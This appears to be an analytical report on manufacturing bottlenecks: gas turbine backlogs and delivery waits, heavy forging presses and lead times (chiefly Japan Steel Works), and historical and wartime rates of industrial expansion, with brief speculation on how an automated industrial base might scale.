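GE Vernova is already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Whether it can meet that date depends on its annual output, which it aims to raise to 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table shows how long the 116 GW backlog would take to deliver at different rates, starting in mid-2026.

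| Yearly deliveries | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GW (pace of the second quarter of 2026) | 9.7 years | early 2036 |
| 14 GW (pace of the first half of 2026) | 8.3 years | late 2034 |
| 20 GW | 5.8 years | spring 2032 |
| 24 GW | 4.8 years | spring 2031 |
| Rising from 20 GW to 30 GW by 2030, as planned | 4.7 years | early 2031 |

The last row assumes output of 10 GW in the second half of 2026, then 20, 24, 27 and 30 GW in the following four years. This gives almost the same date as the company quotes, so a 2031 delivery slot depends on the expansion going to plan. If output stayed at its second-quarter level, some of these customers would wait until 2036.

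The plan's first step is to 20 GW a year, or 5 GW a quarter, which is two-thirds more than the company shipped in the second quarter. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because shipments vary from quarter to quarter and a factory can finish turbines well before it ships them. But Strazik also said that the company was "more than halfway" to selling its 2031 production. If it makes 30 GW that year, more than 15 GW of the 116 GW is for 2031, leaving at most about 100 GW for earlier years. The schedule above would produce 111 GW by the end of 2030, so either some earlier slots are still free or the company expects output to rise more slowly than the schedule assumes.

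Siemens Energy's figures are harder to interpret. Its chief executive, Christian Bruch, put the wait at about three years and expected deliveries of 15 to 16 GW in the current year. At that rate, the company would take about four and a half years to deliver its 69 GW backlog. If it shipped 6 GW every quarter, as it did in the June quarter, it would take just under three years. Bruch's estimate could be right if the company can keep up its best recent pace, or if many customers have ordered for dates well beyond the first free slot.

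American buyers seem to wait longer. Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive for large power equipment, said in Florida in April that Siemens Energy was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, a wait of four to five years (Womack, 2026, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*). Bruch's shorter figure may be an average across regions and turbine sizes, including the medium-sized turbines for which the company has added most of its capacity.

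Some published wait times also cover more than the turbine. In early 2025, Noble described a wait of at least five years for new installations, while Peter Sawicki of Mitsubishi Power said a turbine ordered then would be available between 2028 and 2030, three to five years later. A forecaster who treated Noble's figure as the turbine's lead time and then added time to build the plant might count construction twice.

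### The results of October and November 2026

GE Vernova's total orders rose 96% to $29.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a German stock-market note, *GE Vernova* (2026). That figure includes grid equipment and wind turbines, so gas turbine orders could have fallen even as the total rose. Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* described the turbine business as slowing.

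Signs of a slowdown had appeared earlier. The total of orders and reservations grew by 21 GW in the last quarter of 2025, then by 17 GW and 16 GW in the next two quarters. In July the company forecast a total of at least 125 GW by the end of 2026, which would require only 9 GW of growth in six months. But its forecasts have been cautious. In the autumn of 2025, Utility Dive reported that Strazik expected the total to approach 70 GW by December, but it reached 83 GW.

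Slower growth in the order book would not by itself shorten the wait. GE Vernova signed about 20 GW of orders and reservations in the second quarter of 2026. Once it delivers 5 GW a quarter, signings would have to fall by more than three-quarters for the order book to shrink.

Siemens Energy reported a record year in November, and its gas turbines and grid equipment benefited most from rising demand, according to *Siemens Energy nach dem Rekordjahr* (2026). The company had told investors in June that it saw no slowdown in turbine demand. If GE Vernova's orders did slow in the autumn, a lack of early delivery slots could explain it as much as weaker demand. Strazik said in July that GE Vernova needed more time before it could say when it would sign contracts for 2032 delivery.

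### Orders, capacity and prices

Wood Mackenzie estimates that worldwide orders for gas turbines reached 110 GW in late 2025, while factories could make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Turbine makers give similar estimates of demand. Cavada put it at more than 100 GW a year, over three times the average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. Siemens Energy raised its forecast of annual additions in the coming years from 90–100 GW to 110–120 GW. It attributes 70 to 80 GW of that to a "base market" that includes the switch from coal to gas, and much of the rest to data centers.

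Under the backlog rule, annual orders of 110 GW against capacity of 70 GW, an excess of 57%, add about seven months to the queue each year. If capacity is 60 GW, the excess is 83% and the queue grows by ten months a year. Mitsubishi's lead time has grown faster than either rate. If it was still two years when demand revived at the end of 2023, it grew by three years over the next two and a half. Mitsubishi may have received more than its share of orders, or factories may have delivered less than their stated capacity.

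If all the data-center orders disappeared, the remaining base market of 70 to 80 GW a year would still match or exceed present capacity, so the existing queue would not get shorter until new capacity opened. The 70 to 80 GW estimate comes from a company that sells turbines and benefits when investors expect demand to last. Wood Mackenzie is less optimistic and expects orders to peak in 2026.

The order figures may also leave out some demand. Bruch said many buyers outside the data-center business had put off decisions because so much capacity was going to data centers and the United States. Those buyers could return if waits became shorter, which would slow the recovery.

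Gas turbine prices have risen far more than transformer prices. Wood Mackenzie projects an increase of 195% between 2019 and 2027, to $600 per kilowatt, which implies a 2019 price of about $203 per kilowatt. The turbine for a 400-megawatt unit would go from about $81 million to $240 million. Siemens Energy says that customers will pay extra for early delivery and that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency".

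The turbine makers have therefore responded in both of the ways Zarnowitz described for a firm at full capacity, by raising prices and letting the backlog grow. The queue is still very long even though prices have almost tripled, which suggests that many buyers have no alternative they like as well. It also means that additional output is very valuable, since another 10 GW a year would bring in $6 billion at $600 per kilowatt.

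### The expansion plans

GE Vernova has raised its production plans as orders have grown. In early 2025 it was increasing production from 48 turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by 2026, and it expected its maximum output to stay at roughly 20 GW a year through 2027. Eighteen months later its target was 30 GW by 2030. A manufacturer's stated maximum therefore depends partly on the demand it expects.

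So far the company has expanded mainly by putting more machines into existing factories. It had installed about 325 by mid-2026 and expected to reach about 400 by the end of the year, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. It has also hired hundreds of factory workers. Strazik said that much of the capacity needed for 30 GW would still fit on its existing sites. Adding machines to these sites is faster than building a new plant, but floor space will eventually run out.

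Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines a year since 2025 and plans to add another 15. It is expanding blade and vane production in Tampa, Florida, and combustion-system production in Budapest. It has also enlarged a factory in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, to assemble its biggest model. These projects show that a turbine maker has to expand several kinds of production together.

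Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level. Its chief financial officer, Hiroshi Nishio, said in August 2026 that the work was going smoothly, but that doubling capacity did not mean the company was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

These increases are large for a mature industry but small for an economy that doubles every year or two. GE Vernova's planned rise from 20 to 30 GW between 2026 and 2030 is growth of about 10% a year, or a doubling time of roughly seven years. If worldwide capacity grew at the same rate from 65 GW, it would take more than five years to reach today's 110 GW of orders. The queue would keep growing for most of that time unless orders fell.

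### What holds expansion back

Turbine makers mostly blame their suppliers. Cavada said the bottleneck was the capacity of the whole supply chain, not demand or capital. Wood Mackenzie also points to components, along with a shortage of specialized workers and higher costs from trade measures. Castings are a plausible bottleneck among the components, because foundries serve airlines and the existing turbine fleet as well as new power plants.

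The financial results support Cavada's point about capital. GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash in mid-2026, $4.3 billion more than at the start of the year, even after returning more money to shareholders in six months than in all of 2025. Siemens Energy's free cash flow before tax nearly doubled to €8.8 billion in its 2026 fiscal year. It announced additional share buybacks of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026).

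The buybacks also suggest that the supply chain is only part of the explanation. A company that was certain of demand for another 20 years could use the money to pay foundries in advance for new furnaces, or to build its own. Turbine makers have reason to hold back because they had too much capacity for much of the past decade. Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, told Utility Dive that GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW will depend on firming up future orders.

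A foundry faces the same risk with less information, because the turbine maker holds the customers' deposits and knows which reservations are turning into orders. If foundries wait for firm commitments before they add furnaces, and turbine makers wait for firm orders before they commit, the whole supply chain responds late to a rise in demand. An automated industrial base that planned its own growth could make those commitments years ahead. It would still need skilled labor and equipment to expand the foundries, though robots could supply the labor.

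## Measuring the delay for heavy forgings

A very large forging takes roughly a year to make, and at least one recent order allows two to three and a half years for delivery. These figures are less certain than those for transformers and gas turbines, because no one seems to survey forging lead times regularly and few makers publish separate order books for forgings. The industry's past is better documented. Its leading firm, Japan Steel Works, tripled its capacity for reactor forgings between 2007 and 2011, just before demand collapsed.

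### From molten steel to finished part

In 2008 The Japan Times described how Japan Steel Works made a 600-tonne ingot at its plant in Muroran, Hokkaido. Workers melted steel scrap in an electric furnace and filled five ladles with 120 tonnes each. They blew argon through the metal to remove impurities and added manganese, chromium and nickel to make it harder. Then they poured the steel into a mold, where it formed a rough cylinder 4.2 meters wide. Workers have to pour the ladles without a long gap between them, so the melt shop needs all 600 tonnes of liquid steel ready at about the same time.

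Forges usually pour large ingots in a vacuum to draw out hydrogen, which can crack the steel later. The ingot then takes days to solidify. Impurities collect in the metal that freezes last, so the forge cuts off the ends of the ingot and remelts them as scrap.

At Muroran, workers pressed the ingot, reheated it and pressed it again, five times over three weeks. To make a vessel ring, a forge typically squashes the ingot shorter and wider, punches out the center, and hangs the ring on a thick bar. The press squeezes the wall against the bar while a crane or manipulator turns the ring, so the wall gets thinner and the ring gets wider. To make a rotor, the crew draws the ingot out into a long shaft.

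Heat treatment gives the steel its final strength and toughness. The forge heats the part, cools it quickly in water, and reheats it to a lower temperature to make it less brittle. Machinists cut the part close to its final shape before this treatment and finish it afterward. Inspectors check the steel for cracks and voids with ultrasound and test samples cut from the ends.

Much of the ingot does not end up in the finished forging. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings* (Kawaguchi, Tsukada and colleagues, 1986) describes a reactor vessel flange that weighed up to 238 tonnes and required a 570-tonne ingot, so the part contained only about 42% of the steel.

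Inspections come late, so if ultrasound reveals a serious flaw after heat treatment, the forge may have to start again with a new ingot, and the customer waits for the whole process a second time. Makers do not publish how often this happens. If they rejected one part in ten, they would have to start about 111 to deliver 100. Some flaws also escape inspection. After builders had installed the reactor vessel at Flamanville, the French nuclear regulator announced in 2015 that the vessel's top and bottom contained areas with too much carbon.

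### Manufacturing time

Pressing takes only three weeks, so most of the manufacturing time goes to the other steps. We can estimate the total from Japan Steel Works' accounts for a period of weak demand. According to the company's annual filing, *有価証券報告書* (2016), the division that makes forgings had a backlog of ¥69.5 billion at the end of March 2016 and sales of ¥74.9 billion in the preceding year. The backlog rule gives a lead time of 11 months, or 14 months at the lower sales of about ¥60 billion that the company expected for the following year.

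The company had far more forging capacity than orders at the time, so orders probably spent little of this time in a queue. But the division also sold steel pipe and wind turbine equipment, which may be faster to make. So about a year is a reasonable estimate for a large forging, and the most complex ones could take longer.

A finished reactor vessel takes longer still, because another factory often has to weld the rings together and line them with stainless steel. The World Nuclear Association's *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants* gives several examples:

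- Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys its forgings from other companies, aimed to cut the time for a vessel from three years to two.
- The Spanish manufacturer ENSA received the first of six forgings for a vessel in February 2009 and expected to finish the work by mid-2012.
- The Russian factory Atommash won a contract for two vessels in April 2013 and shipped the first in October 2015, 30 months later, although it had done no nuclear work for about 20 years.

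A growth model should therefore use about one year for a rotor and two to three years for a reactor vessel.

### Why few presses can do the work

Steel at forging temperature resists deformation with a pressure of very roughly 50 megapascals. A 14,000-tonne press can overcome that resistance over about 2.7 square meters, but the end of an ingot 4.2 meters wide covers almost 14, so the crew has to press one strip at a time. Each strip must be wide enough for the squeeze to reach the center of the ingot, where the voids are. A weaker press would mostly deform the outside.

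The largest reactors need a press of 14,000 to 15,000 tonnes and ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes, according to the World Nuclear Association. Westinghouse, the US reactor designer, says its AP1000 reactor needs at least a 15,000-tonne press and 350-tonne ingots. The table shows the main presses on the association's list, which describes the industry as of about 2021.

| Country | Company | Largest presses (tonnes of force) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Start of newest large press |
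|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan Steel Works | 14,000 and 14,000 | 650 | 2010 |
| Japan | Japan Casting & Forging | 13,000 | 500 | 2010 |
| South Korea | Doosan | 17,000 and 13,000 | 540 | 2010 |
| China | China First Heavy Industries | 15,000 and 12,500 | 715 | 2006 |
| China | Shanghai Electric | 16,500 and 12,000 | 600 | 2008 |
| China | China Erzhong | 16,000 and 12,700 | 650 | 2009 |
| Russia | OMZ Izhora | 15,000 and 12,000 | 600 | rebuilt from 2008 |
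| Germany | Saarschmiede | 12,000 and 8,670 | 370 | 2010 |
| Italy | Società delle Fucine | 12,600 | 530 | — |
| France | Creusot Forge | 11,300 and 9,000 | 500 | 2014 |
| India | Bharat Forge | 16,000 and 12,500 | — | — |
| United States | ATI | 15,000 | 175 | — |
| United Kingdom | Sheffield Forgemasters | 10,000 | 200–300 | — |

A forge needs more than a strong press to make the largest parts. ATI's press in the United States has as much force as the larger press at China First Heavy Industries, but it takes ingots only a quarter as heavy. The association says US forges have barely expanded since the 1970s partly because they are not connected to steelworks that could supply 600 tonnes of hot steel. A forge for the largest parts also needs cranes, furnaces and lathes of matching size, and nuclear customers will buy only from suppliers that have passed their quality audits.

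There was also little reason to build such a plant for most of the past half century. According to The Japan Times, the world started fewer than four reactors a year from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 to 2008. One or two forges could supply most of that market.

### The Japan Steel Works expansion

In 2008 Japan Steel Works was the only company that could make the central part of the largest reactor vessels in one piece, and it could supply just four reactors a year. It claimed about 80% of the world market for large nuclear forgings, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear component orders bolster JSW results*. Utilities were paying deposits of $100 million for parts they would not need for years. UniStar, an American-French venture, had reserved forgings in 2006 for a reactor it expected to complete in 2015.

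These deposits worked like the slot reservations that gas turbine makers now sell, and some came from buyers whose projects were uncertain. NRG Energy, a Texas power producer, had already reserved forgings for two reactors when it put its application to build them on hold in February 2008.

Orders were rising much faster than sales. In the year to March 2009, the company's electric and nuclear power division booked orders of ¥59.9 billion and had sales of ¥36.5 billion. The excess was 64% of sales, enough to add almost eight months to the average wait.

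Japan Steel Works had good reason to be cautious about expanding. Its orders plummeted after a new German government promised in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and it lost money for three years in a row. Its president, Masahisa Nagata, ruled out large investments in July 2005, according to *Expanding steelmaking and forging capacity at Muroran, tilting to large nuclear forgings*, from the Shashi database of company histories. But by May 2007 the company was adding capacity before it had the orders to fill it, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders* (2007).

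The French reactor builder Areva then persuaded Japan Steel Works to expand further by agreeing to buy large forgings until at least 2016. In December 2008, the steelmaker announced that it would triple its nuclear capacity by mid-2012, instead of doubling it by mid-2011 as previously planned.

The first phase cost ¥50 billion and ended in March 2010. It paid for a new forging shop with heavy cranes, heat-treatment equipment and a second 14,000-tonne press. A second phase, costing ¥30 billion, was due to finish in 2011. Together the two phases would raise capacity to about 12 sets a year, each set being the forgings for one reactor vessel and its main components. World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain* reported that customers would notice the increase by mid-2012, as parts came out of the new shop. The expansion therefore took about five years from the first investments in 2007 to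 its full effect on deliveries.

The ¥80 billion bought capacity for eight more sets a year, or ¥10 billion (about $106 million at the time) for each set of annual capacity. Ron Pitts of the construction company Fluor estimated in 2008 that the heavy forgings for one reactor cost $300 million to $350 million, although this may include work by other firms. If his figure is right, additional sales would have equaled the cost of the expansion in about four months if the plant were fully used, so the risk was that it would stand idle.

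### Fukushima and the new competitors

After the meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, governments around the world reconsidered their reactor plans, and Japan Steel Works expected orders to fill only 70% of its enlarged capacity. Later that year its president, Ikuo Sato, forecast ¥50 billion of overseas orders by the end of March 2012, and six or seven large steel products a year in the longer term (World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book*).

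The recovery did not come, and in the year to March 2016 orders at the division that makes forgings fell by 42% to ¥39.8 billion, partly because it had won an unusually large pipe order the year before. The company wrote down the value of its Muroran plant by ¥35.4 billion, which it blamed mainly on weak orders for nuclear parts, and reported a net loss of ¥16.6 billion. It said customers were building and replacing reactors later than it had expected.

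Competitors had also arrived sooner than the company predicted. In 2008 Nagata said any rival would need more than five years to catch up with the company's technology. But between the end of 2006 and the end of 2010, seven presses of at least 12,000 tonnes began operating around the world, only one at Japan Steel Works. China First Heavy Industries forged a turbine rotor from a 580-tonne ingot in 2009, about three years after its 15,000-tonne press started up. Doosan had supplied 32 reactor vessels by mid-2017.

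The nuclear energy blog post *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing*, from Atomic Insights, argued that the shortage would not last, since pouring steel was well understood and suppliers were scarce only because demand had been low. It was right about Asia but too optimistic about Britain, where Sheffield Forgemasters had arranged £170 million of financing for a 15,000-tonne press that it expected to start in 2013. A new government canceled its part of the loan in June 2010, and the company did not build the press.

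The result was a large surplus of capacity. Six companies in Japan, South Korea, China and Russia have a combined stated capacity of about 37 sets a year. The World Nuclear Association also gives a lower figure for China, about ten sets a year instead of 16, which would reduce the total to 31. At 1.1 gigawatts (GW) per reactor, 31 to 37 sets are enough for 34 to 41 GW of new reactors each year, or roughly half the world's yearly capacity for making gas turbines. The estimate is uncertain because companies define a set differently and the same presses also make rotors and other parts.

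### Orders in 2025 and 2026

Demand has now returned, and turbines are as important a source of it as reactors. In a July update to its business plan, *中期経営計画「JGP2028」アップデートに関するお知らせ* (2026), Japan Steel Works reported that demand for rotor shafts was far above what it had planned for, and attributed the surge to data centers' need for electricity. Many of these shafts go into the generators and steam turbines of combined-cycle plants, which burn gas and also use the exhaust heat.

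Turbine makers' expansion plans, such as Mitsubishi's aim of doubling its capacity, will add to this demand. If more gas turbines go into combined-cycle plants, the forges will also have to supply more shafts.

Reactor orders are also recovering. In October 2026, Poland's state nuclear company asked Westinghouse to start buying the components with the longest lead times for the country's first AP1000, according to POWER Magazine's *Westinghouse, Poland Begin Long-Lead Item Procurement for Country's First Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). China approved eight reactors at a single meeting in July. Japan Steel Works has received orders for small modular reactors, which produce much less power than conventional reactors. In late 2025, its president told JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, that the AP1000 would be a major opportunity once construction was certain.

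Naval shipbuilding is a steadier source of demand. General Dynamics and Huntington Ingalls have contracts to build 15 nuclear submarines for the US Navy over 12 years (American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $76.6B for Nuclear Subs* (2026)). That is little more than one a year, so it would hardly affect the world's largest presses. It could matter more to the smaller forges in the United States, since navies prefer domestic suppliers for nuclear parts. Little public information is available on how busy those forges are.

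### What recent contracts suggest about lead times

The best recent evidence on lead times is a contract Doosan signed in the summer of 2026. The company will supply eight forgings, each weighing up to 130 tonnes, for steam generators at the Laiyang nuclear plant in China by 2029 (World Nuclear News' *Further Chinese order for Doosan Enerbility forgings* (2026)). The lead time is 28 to 40 months, depending on whether "by 2029" means the start or the end of that year. If the work takes a year, the remaining 16 to 28 months could be queue time.

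Some of that time may not be due to a queue. The forgings are for the plant's fifth and sixth reactors, and the Chinese government approved the two reactors in the plant's first phase only on July 31. The customer may therefore have chosen a later delivery date than the earliest Doosan could offer.

The buyer in this contract, a Chinese equipment maker, went to South Korea even though China has three forges with presses of at least 15,000 tonnes. The Chinese forges may have been busy, or Doosan may have offered a better price or a more proven product. It is hard to tell which, because the Chinese forges' order books and rejection rates are not public.

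### Expanding without a new press

Japan Steel Works plans to raise its capacity for rotor shafts by 50% and to double its capacity for nuclear products between March 2026 and March 2029. The plan does not include a new main press. For rotor shafts, the company is adding equipment before and after the pressing:

- A new manipulator, the machine that grips and turns the hot steel under the press, started work in April 2026.
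- Remelting equipment, which purifies steel by melting it a second time, is due in the year to March 2028.
- A very large lathe for machining the shafts is due in the same year.

According to The Shashi, the company is adding ¥10 billion to a ¥20 billion investment program. The total of ¥30 billion is less than half the cost of the earlier expansion.

The company expects to double its nuclear capacity mainly by hiring more people and using its existing equipment more productively. According to JAIF, the company will also introduce more automation and labor-saving technology. Workers therefore seem to limit nuclear output at Muroran more than the presses do, probably because the plant still has surplus press capacity built before 2011. Robots could help immediately in a plant like this, but it can double its capacity this way only once, because a second doubling would use up the spare press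 capacity and require new presses.

Building a press takes longer and costs more. Naval demand has revived the idea of a larger press in Britain, where the government bought Sheffield Forgemasters in 2021 to protect the supply of submarine parts and planned to invest up to £400 million over ten years. That money pays for a 13,000-tonne press as well as other equipment and buildings, so the total is a poor guide to the cost of a press. The timeline is also a poor guide, because a government replacing old equipment at a working plant has less reason to hurry than a company with a long queue of customers.

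### Presses that need forgings

Large presses contain large steel parts that existing forges help to make. This could limit growth if each new press used a large share of existing forging capacity. Press builders rarely publish the weights of individual parts, but we can roughly estimate that share.

A 14,000-tonne press might have four steel columns that hold its top and bottom beams together and stretch when the press pushes down on an ingot. To keep the tension at a cautious 100 megapascals, the columns need a combined cross-section of about 1.4 square meters. Each would be 66 centimeters in diameter and, at a length of 20 meters, would weigh about 54 tonnes. Three hydraulic cylinders with their rams might weigh another 110 tonnes each. Together, these parts would contain about 550 tonnes of forged steel, with no single piece much heavier than 70 tonnes.

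None of these pieces needs a press as big as the one it will be part of. A forge that can handle a 200-tonne ingot could make all of them, and several countries have such a forge. An industrial base could therefore build its first very large press using smaller ones.

The forgings for a new press also take up only a modest share of an existing large press's time. Kawaguchi and colleagues put the main forgings for one large reactor vessel at about 965 tonnes. A press that made the forgings for four such vessels a year would produce 3,860 tonnes, so the 550 tonnes needed for a new press would take about 14% of its yearly output, or seven weeks. If typical vessels need half as much steel, the share rises to 28%. In an industrial base that doubled every year, each existing press would have to provide the forgings for one new press a year, which would still leave about three-quarters of its capacity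 for turbines, reactors and other products.

The beams at the top and bottom are heavier than the columns and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Builders often cast them, which takes a large melt shop and a mold but no press. They can also weld the beams from thick steel plate or bolt them together from smaller castings. Or they can wind high-strength steel wire tightly around a frame made of many pieces, so that the wire carries the tension in place of forged columns. Chinese engineers have used wire-wound frames for presses of 36,000 tonnes and more. These designs replace a few enormous parts with many ordinary ones but require more machining and assembly, which robots could do.

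The forge's other machines also need cast and forged parts. Large lathes have heavy cast beds and forged spindles, and the mills that roll thick plate need forged rolls. Japan Steel Works' annual report to investors, *統合報告書 2025* (2025), lists rolls for steel mills among the company's products. But makers can bolt a lathe bed together from sections, and a mill roll is much smaller than a reactor flange.

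The need for forgings to build new forging presses is therefore a smaller obstacle than the time it takes to build each round of presses. A new press needs forgings that take months to make, then assembly, a building, furnaces and cranes. Japan Steel Works took two to three years to bring a second 14,000-tonne press into use, even though it already had one and decades of experience.

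## Finding how fast makers can add capacity

When makers of heavy equipment have seriously tried to expand, they have doubled their output in about two and a half to three years. They did so with human workers, and usually while worrying that demand would collapse before the new capacity paid for itself. How much faster they could expand depends on whether they were held back by that worry or by a shortage of parts, skills and machinery.

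### From an expansion to a doubling time

If output multiplies by m in t years, the doubling time is:

doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln m

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If output quadruples in six years, it has doubled twice, or once every three years, and the formula gives the same answer (6 × 0.69 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 3). It also works for increases that are not an exact number of doublings.

| Case | Increase | Period | Doubling time |
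|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works, capacity for reactor forgings | 4 to 12 sets a year | 2007–2011 | 2.5 years |
| GE's turbine plant in Greenville, South Carolina | 68 to 275 turbines a year | 1996–2001 | 2.5 years |
| World output of gas turbines for power generation | 750 to 1,200 a year | 1998–2000 | 2.9 years |
| GE Vernova, heavy-duty turbines (planned) | 48 to about 75 a year | 2024–2026 | 3.1 years |
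| GE Vernova, total gas turbine output (planned) | 20 to 30 GW a year | 2026–2030 | 6.8 years |
| US deliveries of power transformers (rough estimate) | 1.5 times | 2019–2025 | about 10 years |

These doubling times depend on the start and end points chosen. Japan Steel Works' is 3.2 years if the period ends in mid-2012, when World Nuclear News expected customers to notice the increase. GE Vernova's rises from 3.1 years to 4.5 if the starting point is 55 turbines a year, the figure in Turbomachinery International's *Gas Turbine Market Report*, instead of 48.

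One fast expansion also doesn't prove that a maker could keep growing at the same rate. Japan Steel Works tripled its capacity by adding enough to make eight more sets a year. To triple it again in the next four years, the company would have had to add enough to make 24 more sets a year.

A maker's doubling time depends on how many factories it builds at once as well as on how long each takes to build. If a factory takes two years to build, a company with one factory can double its output in two years by building one more, or quadruple it by building three more at once, provided there are enough machines, parts and workers for the new factories.

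### The gas turbine boom of 1998 to 2002

Turbine makers have been through a boom about as large as the present one before. According to POWER, world orders reportedly peaked at 108 GW in 2000, close to the 110 GW of late 2025. Buyers paid reservation fees then too, and some tried to buy production slots from one another.

Factories raised gas turbine output quickly. *The Gas Turbine-Powered Electrical Power Generation Market*, a 2001 forecast by Franus, estimated that world output rose from just over 750 turbines in 1998 to just over 1,200 in 2000, or about 26% a year. The count includes every turbine above 200 kilowatts, so many were far smaller than a heavy-duty unit.

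Greenville is a better guide to large turbines. The plant belonged to GE, the conglomerate that GE Vernova was part of until 2024. It built 68 turbines in 1996 and expected to build more than 275 in 2001, according to *More Than Just Hot Air*, an article apparently from 2001. Most of the growth probably came after 1998, when the orders arrived. World output fell in 1997 and 1998, so Greenville may have built no more turbines in 1998 than in 1996. In that case, it would have quadrupled its output in three years, doubling every 1.5 years.

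GE did this without enlarging the plant. It hired 600 people, bringing the workforce to 2,700, and looked for whatever was slowing down each machine. One machine cut slots into rotors, but its cutting blades dulled too quickly, and the cheapest fix was a different lubricant. GE made hundreds of similar changes. Its annual report for 2001 mentions reductions of up to 45% in cycle times, the time a stage of the work takes.

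Greenville's output quadrupled even though each turbine took at least 18 months to build. That build time fits the estimate that manufacturing a turbine today takes one to two years.

By the end of the boom, GE was shipping turbines on a scale that GE Vernova does not plan to reach this decade. GE sold 362 large gas turbines in 2002. If they averaged only 100 MW each, they totaled 36 GW, while GE Vernova's target for 2030 is 30 GW. GE also said in 2002 that the number of its heavy-duty turbines in service had nearly doubled in four years.

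Revenue at GE's energy business rose by $2.6 billion in 2002, mainly because it shipped more equipment. The company attributed $2.2 billion of the increase to volume and only $0.2 billion to price. In the current boom, by contrast, turbine prices have almost tripled while output has grown much more slowly.

Greenville's expansion may be hard to repeat. The plant had been through years of slow sales, so it started with idle machines and underemployed staff. If the 600 new workers were a net addition, the workforce grew by less than a third while output quadrupled, which would be hard to achieve in a plant that was already busy. GE had also prepared for growth by investing in its F-class turbines in the mid-1990s, when by its own account "hardly anyone was buying".

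Turbines have also become larger. *More Than Just Hot Air* gives a weight of 300 tons, while E&E News' *The wonder and woe of GE's turbine business* describes a newer Greenville model that weighs 950,000 pounds (475 tons). A larger turbine needs more floor space and bigger castings, but it also produces more power. If factories build fewer turbines, their output in gigawatts should therefore fall less than the number of turbines.

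Growth was already slowing before the boom ended. GE delivered 86 heavy-duty turbines in the last quarter of 2001, 18% more than a year earlier (GE 2002). At that rate, deliveries would take about four years to double. The plants may have been reaching their limits, or GE may have expected the slump, since customers were already asking to postpone deliveries.

### What robot and car factories show

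*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, gives a more optimistic picture of how fast factories can expand. It considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand soared. It first looks at how fast robot production is growing now and how much other industries accelerated after past shocks, then examines what a scale-up would require, including factories, workers and components.

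Researchers found that a new factory in China takes six to nine months to build at best, and usually 10 to 12. In most Western countries it takes more than two years. Their main example of a fast build is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing plant can be almost as quick. Ford switched a plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

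The historical comparison uses the factor by which production grew each year before and after a shock. The last column below gives the doubling time at the growth rate after the shock.

| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
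| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

Denain and Rivière concluded that a shock raises an industry's yearly multiple of output by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The range excludes synthetic rubber, which grew from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry, and drones, whose multiple rose by a factor of only 1.2. For an industry with flat output, the range implies a doubling time of ten and a half months to two years.

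World turbine output in the boom grew more slowly than this, by a factor of 1.26 a year. If Greenville's growth did begin in 1998, its output grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is within the range. Wartime governments could redirect whole industries and guarantee to buy what they made, an advantage that turbine makers lacked. Car factories could switch to tanks and aircraft, but few plants have the equipment to cast turbine blades or press a 500-tonne ingot.

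Checking the supply of components also lowered the study's estimates. Extrapolating from past shocks suggested that the world could make 10 to 30 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. After accounting for the time to build factories and for the supply of reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, Denain and Rivière considered 5 to 10 million plausible and thought more than 15 million would require unusual luck. A similar check on heavy equipment would have to include castings, bushings and electrical steel, some of which are harder to scale up than reducers. A reducer plant works to tolerances of micrometers but needs no clean room, whereas a foundry has to grow each blade for the hottest part of a turbine as a single crystal.

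Car and robot factories show that a building need not take years to put up, and that a company with enough money can install and staff a large production line in under a year. This applies best to transformer plants, where most of the work is indoor assembly. It applies less well to turbine foundries, where a new furnace is of little use until its castings reliably pass inspection. It applies least to forges. Japan Steel Works needed two to three years to add a press of a kind it already operated.

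A new maker of heavy equipment has to pass its customers' long audits before it can sell to them, while a carmaker can sell vehicles from a new plant within months. An industrial base that bought the equipment it made could shorten the paperwork, but it would still have to find out whether the new factory's products work.

Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly left out robots helping to build more robots. Their factory times are therefore a baseline for expansion before robots contribute much.

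### Why waiting can pay

A transformer plant or forging shop can last for decades, and its owner can't easily sell it if demand disappears, because most potential buyers would be rivals with the same problem. That risk makes it worthwhile to delay even an investment that looks profitable.

Suppose a new plant costs $100 million, has no resale value, and would earn $30 million a year for as long as demand lasts. In a year, the maker will learn whether demand is permanent or has vanished, and the two outcomes are equally likely. At an interest rate of 10%, a permanent income of $30 million a year is worth $300 million.

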